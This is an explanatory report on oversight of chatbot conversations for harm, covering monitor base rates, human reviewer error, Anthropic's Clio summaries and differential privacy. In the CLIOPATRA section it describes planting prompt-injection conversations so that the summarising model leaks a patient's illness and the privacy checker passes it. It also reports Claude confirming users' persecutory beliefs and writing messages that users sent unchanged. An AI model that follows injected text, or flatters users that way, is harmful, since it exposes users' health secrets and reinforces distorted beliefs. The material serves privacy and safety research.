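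The better monitor finds five more people in danger than the earlier one and raises the same number of false alarms. For half of its alerts to be correct, it would have to flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless conversations instead of 1 in 100. When a harm is more common, a larger share of alerts is correct. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and if the same share of conversations did, about one alert in 22 would be correct.

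Many people would accept 106 readings to save a life, but far fewer would accept them to catch a flattering reply. An alert doesn't have to lead to a reading, though. The software could show a crisis line to all 10,094 users without any stranger seeing what they wrote, although nearly 10,000 of them would get an interruption they didn't need.

Confirming that a monitor catches 95 percent of harms is also hard, because finding each harm it missed would take about 198,000 random readings of unflagged conversations. An easier method is to plant conversations known to be harmful and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 95 of 100, its true rate for cases like those is probably between 89 and 98 percent. Determining whether real cases resemble the planted ones is usually harder than measuring this rate.

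### How reliable human reviewers are

These calculations all rely on a human reader to judge which conversations are harmful, as do many proposals for AI oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common arrangements: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall performance. The first two depend on people noticing rare problems, an ability psychologists have studied since the Second World War.

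In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for up to two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of this research, notes that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about whether tired observers become worse at telling a signal from the background or just less willing to report a doubtful one.

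The best evidence from real work suggests that chat reviewers need not stop after half an hour. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts who examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. The experts detected cancer just as well after 200 women's mammograms as at the start of a session. They also raised fewer false alarms, since the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent. The team found only four earlier studies of the decline in vigilance in real workplaces, with mixed results. But the mammogram experts chose their own pace and breaks, which a contractor with a quota of chats to rate may not be able to do.

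Rarity is a more serious problem than tiredness. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so about 1 percent of the cases they saw had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, and missed 12 percent of the cancers when half the cases had one. Rarity was not the only difference between the settings, since the radiologists knew that the second reading was a study. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment with the same pattern. People missed 7 percent of targets that appeared half the time, 16 percent of those that appeared 10 percent of the time, and 30 percent of those that appeared 1 percent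 of the time.

In the example above, about 1 percent of the monitor's alerts contain real harms, which is almost exactly this last rate. If reviewers missed 30 percent of those harms, the process would find about 67 of the original 100 harmful conversations instead of 95, after the same 10,000 readings. Reviewing chats is different from reading mammograms, so the true figure could be better or worse. In a random sample read without a monitor's help, harms are a hundred times rarer.

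Reviewers may also defer to the software they are supposed to check, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The product was fake and made far more mistakes than a hospital would be likely to tolerate, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often the bias does damage in practice.

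Other results are more mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings swayed inexperienced readers of brain scans but did not change how often very experienced readers rated a scan as normal. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. The trial did not include planted errors to test whether doctors would catch them.

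PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors.

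Even attentive experts disagree about what counts as harm. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations, the clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. A provider that measures a 1 percent error rate against one clinician's judgement might get a quite different rate against another's.

Automating the whole task would not solve this. Fox and colleagues tested AI judges that compare a medical scribe's note with the transcript of the consultation. The judges were fairly good at spotting facts that the researchers had added or altered, but were close to guessing when a fact was missing, which is the most common error in published audits of scribes. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two methods flagged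 only 36.9 percent of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete notes. The researchers had hoped to use clinicians' notes as the correct answers, but gave this up because all 98 they checked differed from the transcript in some way that mattered.

The error rate of human review therefore needs to be measured separately. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard whose timing and failures need direct testing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes planting flaws and measuring the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. For a therapy service, clinicians could write the planted conversations so that the test would not expose any user.

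Planted cases may also make reviewers better at the job. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people missed fewer rare targets when researchers mixed in known ones and told them afterwards whether they had been right. The known targets apparently have to resemble the real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried earlier. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. With more false alarms, reviewers in an intimate setting might send more harmless conversations on for further investigation. Clinicians also cannot plant examples of harms that nobody has thought of yet.

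## Auditing by machine-written summaries of many conversations

Finding a harm that nobody foresaw usually requires a person to read conversations. Anthropic now has its own models do much of that reading. Its system Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026, uses Claude to read thousands or millions of conversations and describe what groups of them have in common. Analysts see the descriptions and counts, but not the conversations. This is an aggregate audit, an examination that releases only facts about many conversations together.

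### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. A small Claude model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wants. Anthropic instructs it to leave out names, places, phone numbers and other identifying details. If a woman asks how to talk to her husband Mark about his drinking, the answer might be that the user wanted advice on discussing a partner's alcohol use.
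2. Software groups similar answers into clusters. It first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then places a number of centre points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
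3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. One man's ten conversations about his divorce cannot form a cluster of their own.
4. A larger Claude model reads 50 answers from the cluster and 50 similar answers from outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description. Anthropic again instructs it to leave out private information.
5. Another model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that score 1 or 2. A description scores 3 if it might narrow the users down to a few thousand people.

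Private information here includes facts about small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. A person reading one conversation a minute would need almost 1,700 hours to get through them.

None of these steps is reliable alone. Because Clio produces free text, the researchers found it difficult to apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published results. They instead combined the steps, hoping that one would stop what another let through.

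Clio limits who sees conversations, but not how long the provider keeps them. It analyzes stored conversations, so a hacker or a court could still obtain the originals. It excludes certain customers whose conversations Anthropic has agreed not to keep.

### The 2024 tests

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages. They knew the true mix of topics, so they could compare it with Clio's results. Clio assigned 94 percent of the conversations to the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. It got 84 percent right on a separate set about disturbing topics, such as drug manufacture and dangerous home medical procedures. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

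Staff also read 200 real conversations, half of which safety software had flagged, and judged 96 percent of Claude's summaries accurate. The inaccurate summaries usually left out some of what the user had asked for in a long conversation. Checking the tool therefore still required people to read some users' conversations, which the tool was meant to avoid.

In the privacy test of 5,000 conversations, a model acting as auditor found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, about 1.5 percent of the answers from the first step, and none of the final descriptions. The same auditor had been right on 98 percent of 1,237 test examples.

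The finding of no leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because 5,000 conversations produce far fewer descriptions. There would be about 50 if each cluster held 100 conversations, as the researchers assumed when estimating costs. By the rule of three, if none of 50 descriptions leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 6 percent. The test also looked only for accidental leaks.

### What Clio revealed about misuse and safety filters

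Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they pointed to a network of automated accounts producing spam. Anthropic banned the network and also removed a group of accounts that had used one elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude.

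The researchers then looked for faults in Anthropic's safety filters. Claude rated how worrying each of 500,000 conversations was, and the researchers found clusters where its ratings disagreed with the filters. The filters wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, questions about computer security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 percent of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Claude's ratings could be wrong too, though on 200 conversations they matched human ratings fairly closely. An engineer could use findings like these to start repairing a filter without reading anyone's conversation.

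But this safety work did not use all five steps. When Anthropic looks for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to accounts. A few authorised staff may then read the conversations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises that employees get no access to raw conversations, but this describes how Clio is used to study broad patterns. The evidence that Clio catches abusers therefore comes from a version with weaker privacy protection, and the fully protected version might not have caught them.

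### Measuring harm in personal conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, also used Clio to measure harms closer to those a therapy chatbot could cause. They ran it on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the AI. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 1 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The potential for harm was concentrated in areas such as relationships and health.

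The descriptions give examples of the conversations behind these numbers. In some clusters, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and advised users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send these messages unchanged, and some later regretted it.

Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow one person across conversations and could have missed a dependence that built up over thirty short chats. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

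Even a large sample contains few cases of a rare harm. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.002 percent, or around five conversations, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be a third of the estimate or more than twice as high, even if Claude classified every conversation correctly.

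### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

A company that audits itself can avoid awkward questions. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups write their own questions. The groups were a Stanford University lab that studies social and language technologies, an Oxford University lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

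The groups wrote the questions and Anthropic ran them. The groups received descriptions and counts but never saw a conversation. By contract, Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

Anthropic staff read every description before sharing it, and redacted or removed some. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the shares:

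| Group | Product studied | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code, a programming tool | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question. Anthropic withdrew all the results for it because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. In clusters that described misuse, the company says it redacted only how users had got around its safeguards, not what they had attempted. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. The shares are small, but an outside safety auditor might particularly want to see how safeguards fail.

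The groups' independence had other limits. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs, and had the final say on what data to share. The pilot also excluded business customers, including companies that build their own products on Claude, so it would not have covered a therapy app or talking toy built on Claude.

In early results, the Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Oxford's findings are more relevant to therapy. People were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. The data cannot show which caused which, but a company that trained a chatbot to please its users would have an obvious reason to make it disagree less.

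Anthropic also gave the descriptions to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with an account of the attacks it wanted to guard against. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users, but identified none. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source program, because the description echoed the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since it exposed no person or small group, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

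What counts as a privacy breach depends, for Anthropic, on how sensitive the subject is. Anthropic worries much less about a cluster that can be narrowed down to twenty real people who like swimming than about one that can be narrowed down to twenty who want to end a relationship. By that standard, summaries of therapy conversations would need larger clusters than most.

### Mistakes that nobody can check

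A poorly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. Its staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups instead tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. A therapy service could test its questions on conversations that clinicians had written or users had donated, but these might also differ from the ones no one can read.

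Summaries tend to overstate harms when the question forces an answer. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude about every user's attitude to running. If a user only wanted book recommendations, Claude may answer that the user dislikes running and prefers to sit. Similarly, if a researcher asks what the chatbot did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one. If 1 in 100 conversations on a therapy service goes badly, the other 99 will also end up in clusters that describe problems unless Claude can answer "no problem". Anthropic advises researchers to allow that answer, or to pick out worrying conversations with a separate classifier first.

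The descriptions can also exaggerate. Anthropic's instructions slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps reveal real harms but makes ordinary behaviour sound worse. Agreement with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Therapists often have good reason to agree with a client, so an auditor learns little from such a label until someone has checked what it covers.

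The 2024 accuracy figures are not reassuring for therapy, because they cover the topics of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues did not test how well Claude judges a chatbot's conduct or a user's feelings, which matter more in therapy. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, though about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A conversation in which someone asks for a recipe and then mentions wanting to die might appear only under cooking.

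Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so a cluster that grows from one month to the next may not mean that a harm is spreading. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories for counting, and clusters for learning what each category contains. Sharma and colleagues did roughly this.

### Planting conversations to expose a patient

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests deliberate attempts to cause a leak. The attacker is an outsider who knows a little about a target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which illness the target has discussed with a chatbot. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's closely enough to join the same cluster. The planted conversations contain text that the summarising model mistakes for instructions (prompt injection), and the published description may then reveal the illness.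 The minimum cluster size gives no protection, because a large cluster can still contain only one real patient.

The researchers attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system that they had built, not the live one, and ran it with four families of AI models. They mixed real WildChat conversations with artificial ones from invented patients, whose illnesses came from a list of 47. They targeted 100 of these patients, one at a time.

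Even without any attack, when a Claude model summarised the patients' conversations in the first step, 49 percent of its answers still gave the disease and 53 percent gave the patient's gender. Neither detail alone identifies anyone, but someone who knows the patient may be able to identify them from both details together with an age and a symptom.

The researchers measured the attack in two ways. In one version the attacker always names a disease, and guesses when the summaries are no help. The success rate is the share of patients for whom the answer is right. In a more cautious version, the attacker answers only when a summary appears to reveal the disease. The abstention rate is the share of patients for whom this attacker gives no answer, and precision is the share of the answers given that are correct. These were the results with 1,000 WildChat conversations and one known symptom:

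| Model family | Success rate (always answers) | Abstention rate (cautious) | Precision (cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 35% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 83% | 100% |

An attacker who guessed without seeing any summaries succeeded 22 percent of the time, so Claude's 34 percent is only modestly better than guessing. Using an AI model to interpret the summaries raised the success rate to 39 percent with Claude and 81 percent with Qwen. The cautious attacker is more dangerous than the 34 percent figure suggests, because this attacker learned the disease of 17 patients in 100 and could be confident of every answer.

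The attack works less often on larger collections, because the planted conversations are less likely to land in the target's cluster. The researchers showed this in a further test of the cautious attacker, who now knew five symptoms. With the Claude models, the results were:

| Conversations analysed | Abstention rate | Patients for whom the attacker answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74% | 26% |
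| 10,000 | 92% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 2% |

At 100,000 conversations, precision was still 100 percent, compared with 53.2 percent for guessing. The main tests used 100 patients, so 2 percent is two people, too few to estimate either the rate or the precision exactly. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a handful of users with certainty is a serious breach, because privacy has to hold for every user, not just on average.

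Across the four model families, the attacker extracted a disease from 163 descriptions, and the model that runs Clio's final privacy check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its stated reasons were that the text named nobody and that age and gender are common details. The attack was much less precise against Urania, a similar system with differential privacy.

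### Whether anyone could do it in practice

When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its appendix on the pilot, the company argues that planting conversations is possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight cluster, and get past automated and human review.

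Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance, and that publishing the summaries gives attackers a motive. They do not think the Imperial audit rules out their attack, since the lab received finished descriptions and so could not plant anything.

As evidence of scale, they cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day.

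That campaign proves that someone can push enormous numbers of exchanges through Claude, but Alibaba wanted to train its own models and could spend heavily to do it. A person who wants to know one neighbour's diagnosis is unlikely to go so far. Random sampling also protects the target, however many conversations an attacker plants. If a study samples one conversation in 100, the target's conversation has a 99 percent chance of being left out. Combined with the 2 percent rate in the test, this would leave the attacker a chance of about 1 in 5,000. Anthropic's argument is the stronger one for a very large service that samples its traffic.

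A small therapy service is more exposed, because it might have only 10,000 conversations to analyse, the size at which the attacker got answers for 8 percent of patients, and it might summarise all of them instead of a sample. In Anthropic's threat model, the attacker knows only what a member of the public could find out, but the likely attacker here is someone like a husband or parent, who already knows the target's age and symptoms, and perhaps when the conversations took place. Such a service would do better to show its summaries to a few auditors than to publish them, since the attack fails if the attacker cannot read them.

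### Which jobs of oversight summaries can do

Of the five jobs of oversight, summaries are most useful for discovering harms that nobody foresaw, as long as the harms recur. At Grow Therapy, asking how the coach responds to conflict might have revealed its tendency to side with clients, whereas asking about topics would have grouped the same conversations under relationship advice. Summaries would miss a single terrible conversation because small clusters are removed. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

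Summaries can also measure a known harm if the provider uses fixed categories, allows the answer "none", and tests separately how often the model classifies conversations correctly. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a newer system that samples conversations every day and can show daily and even hourly patterns. A provider with such a system might notice within days that an update had made its chatbot more sycophantic.

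These summaries cannot stop a harm in progress. A daily report comes too late for someone who has just taken an overdose, and the steps that protect users' privacy remove the information a rescuer would need to find that person.

Summaries also cannot verify which system is running. METR's sample covered periods before and after the release of a new Claude model so that the group could compare usage. A similar comparison might show signs that a toymaker had switched models, but a change in what children talk about could look much the same. The company also runs the analysis itself, so an outsider who receives only the summaries has to trust that they came from the real conversations.

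Holding someone accountable for a particular injury requires the conversation, which the protected version of Clio never releases. Summaries could still help show what a company knew. If a provider's March summaries described its chatbot encouraging self-harm, and a user died in June after similar conversations, the family could ask what the company had done since March, without seeing anyone else's chats.

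## Differential privacy and the counting of rare harms

Clio's protection against leaks depends on how well AI models follow instructions, and Annamalai and colleagues showed that planted conversations can defeat it. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one record. Before anyone sees the result, software adds enough random noise that the result would look much the same if any one record were missing. This makes rare harms harder to see, because they barely change the result either. How much harder depends on whether the provider already knows what to count and on who adds the noise.

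### What the guarantee means

Take two collections of records, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A procedure M, which involves some randomness, turns a collection into a published result. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, plus a very small extra probability δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Suppose a husband thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a therapy service's records include one of his wife's conversations. Ignoring δ, the published statistics can raise those odds to at most 2.7 to 9, or about 23 percent. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the statistics could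 in principle make him almost certain.

The guarantee covers whatever the provider treats as one record. If that is a conversation, a client who has had 30 conversations gets only a combined guarantee of ε = 30, which offers almost no protection. Therapy clients come back, so a therapy service should apply the guarantee to each person rather than each conversation. This requires limiting how much each person can add to the statistics, or adding more noise.

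Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee, because their ε values add up. A service that publishes monthly statistics about the same people, each at ε = 1, reaches a total of 12 after a year. A provider's privacy budget is the highest total it is willing to reach. The values do not add up across separate analyses of groups that share no records, and further calculations on a published result do not increase the total.

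A claim of differential privacy therefore means little without ε, δ, the unit and the number of releases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. The agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help organisations judge such promises.

### Counting a known harm

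Suppose a therapy service has a million users with one conversation each, and wants to publish how often its chatbot failed to show a crisis line when it should have. A server that the users trust reads the conversations, counts the failures, and adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and sharply peaked at zero. With ε = 1:

1. One user can change the count by at most 1.
2. The noise therefore needs a scale of 1/ε = 1.
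3. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, or about 1.4.

If there were 100 failures, the published figure would be within 3 of the truth about 95 percent of the time. The noise stays the same size however many users there are, so a large service loses almost no accuracy. If the service published monthly figures about the same users and kept the year's total at ε = 1, the noise in each figure would have a standard deviation of about 17. A count of 100 would still be visible, but a rise from 100 to 115 might be noise.

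Errors in the monitor matter much more. The monitor in the earlier example wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations. If the true rate were 1.01 percent, there would be 100 more false alarms, as many as there are real cases.

### Finding a harm that nobody listed

The same server could also look for new harms by having a model label whatever went wrong in each conversation, but the label itself can expose someone. If only one conversation produced the label "advised skipping insulin to lose weight", the label could not appear without that user's record. The first term on the right of the formula is then zero, so the server may publish the label with probability at most δ.

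The usual solution is to add noise to each label's count and publish only labels whose noisy count exceeds a threshold τ. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give a formula for τ. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, it works like this:

1. The noise is a whole number between −τ and τ, and the chance that it equals *k* (for *k* of zero or more) is about 0.46 × e^(−*k*).
2. A label with one real case can exceed τ only if the noise takes its largest value, τ, which has a chance of 0.46 × e^(−τ).
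3. Setting this chance to 10⁻⁸ gives τ = ln(0.46 × 10⁸) ≈ 17.6, which rounds up to 18.

A label therefore needs a noisy count of at least 19 to appear. With 19 real cases it appears 73 percent of the time, with 18 cases 27 percent, and with ten cases about once in 11,000 times. A new harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people would produce about 100 cases among a million users and easily exceed the threshold. Among 100,000 users it would produce about ten cases and almost certainly stay hidden.

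Real thresholds can be higher. If each conversation can contribute five labels, the same formula gives a threshold of 89. The model must also use the same label each time, since 100 cases spread evenly over ten wordings would all go unreported. Accepting less privacy lowers the threshold somewhat. With one label per conversation, doubling ε to 2 lowers it from 18 to 10, while making δ a hundred times larger lowers it only to 14.

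### Randomising answers on the device

If users do not trust any server, each device can add the noise itself. Suppose software in a talking doll decides whether the doll has encouraged a child to keep a secret from her parents, and reports yes or no to the toymaker. Under randomised response, a method survey researchers devised for embarrassing questions, the doll is programmed to send the wrong answer some of the time. For ε = 1, it sends the true answer with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.731, and the opposite with probability about 0.269. The first probability is e times the second, as the definition requires.

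With a million dolls and 100 real cases, the toymaker can estimate the total as follows:

1. If there were no real cases, about 268,900 dolls would still answer yes.
2. The 100 real cases raise this expected number by 100 × (0.731 − 0.269), or about 46.
3. The number of yes answers has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269), or about 443.
4. To estimate the real cases, the toymaker subtracts 268,900 from the yes answers and divides by 0.462. This gives a standard error of 443/0.462, or about 960.

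An estimate with a standard error of 960 is too noisy to detect 100 cases. With *n* dolls, the standard error is about 0.96√*n*, while a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 produces *n*/10,000 cases. The number of cases equals two standard errors when *n*/10,000 = 1.92√*n*, so √*n* is about 19,200 and *n* is about 370 million. Even with that many dolls, which is more than the population of the United States, the harm would be only just distinguishable from zero.

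### Adding up answers that no server can read

Secure aggregation is a middle course that reveals the total but not the individual answers. A doll whose answer is 1 sends a random number, say 738, to one server and −737 to another. Neither number alone reveals the answer. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the dolls, and the sum of the two totals is the true count. The method no longer protects individual answers if the companies running the servers combine their records.

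An exact total can still expose someone, because anyone who knows all the other answers can subtract them. To prevent this, each doll can add a little noise to its answer, so that the total contains about as much noise as a trusted server would have added. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) calls this distributed differential privacy. A harm that affects 100 children in a million still shows up in the total, although no server has read any child's answer. The protection works only if enough of the dolls are genuine, because an attacker's fake dolls can leave out their noise.

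Elkordy (2023), in *Federated Analytics*, describes federated analytics as drawing insights from data held by many separate parties, coordinated by a central body such as a service provider. Its tools include secure aggregation and sealed processing, which runs the computation on protected hardware meant to keep the operator out. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) treats these as the two feasible defences against the use of a server to spy on its users.

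Cheu and colleagues describe a system that Google already uses. Phones encrypt data and upload it, a language model running inside sealed hardware sorts it into categories, and only noisy totals leave the hardware. Google has used the system to find which topics appear in transcripts from its Recorder app. The model can be larger than one that runs on a phone, so it should make fewer mistakes. The system also limits how many results each upload can contribute to, which stops Google from secretly exceeding the privacy budget.

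In 2025 the system treated each upload as a separate record, so a person who uploaded frequently had less protection. Slides about the system, published in 2026 by the computing association USENIX, give ε = 1 per user for discovering new labels.

### How Urania summarises conversations

Urania, a system from Google Research, produces summaries like Clio's but with differential privacy. It works in four stages:

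1. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence, and software converts the sentence into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. The software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never releases the assignments.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
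4. Another model writes the cluster's name and description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

Prompt injection cannot break the privacy guarantee, because the last model receives only the keywords that remain after the noise-adding step. But the summaries cannot be more specific than those keywords.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Clio's code is not public, so they compared it with a simplified version that they had built themselves. They measured how many of the topics in the non-private summaries also appeared in Urania's. The total ε below adds 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for creating the keyword list:

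| Researchers' name for the setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

Even at the "high privacy" setting, one conversation can multiply the chance of a result by up to about 148. Most topics are also lost at that setting, with the number of clusters falling from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300. The researchers suspect that the private clustering drops certain kinds of conversation altogether, but they couldn't tell which kinds.

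An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons, perhaps because they sounded more comprehensive, but the examples are less encouraging. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private pipeline filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A safety team that relied on such vague labels could easily miss a cluster about self-harm.

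For the leakage test, Liu and colleagues made collections of up to 100 artificial conversations and ran each pipeline 200 times. Half of the runs included one sensitive conversation about health. They then used a simple detector to predict from the summaries whether that conversation had been present. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private pipeline, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

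This is weak evidence for Urania. With 100 runs of each kind, chance can easily move a score by 0.04, so the two pipelines may not differ. The test also used ε = 21, and at that setting the formula permits a factor of more than a billion. Urania may still leak little in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### A much smaller budget for image requests

A Google study from November 2026 used a far stricter limit. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people had asked for images. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and measured 21 features, such as whether the user wanted people in the picture. The published statistics together used a privacy budget of at most ε = 0.04, with δ = 0, so one conversation could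 change the probability of any result by only about 4 percent.

Random sampling helps make such a small budget possible, because any given conversation will probably be left out. If a study samples one conversation in 100 and analyses the sample at ε = 1, the full collection has a guarantee of ε = ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017. The unit of protection was still a single conversation, so someone with 25 image conversations in the collection would have a combined ε of up to 1, which is a strong guarantee.

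The team dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations as an extra precaution. They could not check the model's classifications by reading conversations, and they treat their results as evidence of directions and rankings, not precise amounts. They analysed users' requests, not the images users received. Requests are enough for market research, but a study of a therapy chatbot's safety would have to analyse the replies.

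### Starting from the questions

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts instead with the questions that analysts want to answer. A model works out which attributes matter, such as a patient's symptoms and the tests a doctor suggested. It then builds a tree of categories for each attribute. Some categories come from the data and must pass a privacy threshold. This can miss uncommon categories, so a model proposes others from its general knowledge. Finally, the software creates a table of artificial records with roughly the same patterns as the real ones. Analysts can ask any number of questions about this table without using more of the privacy budget.

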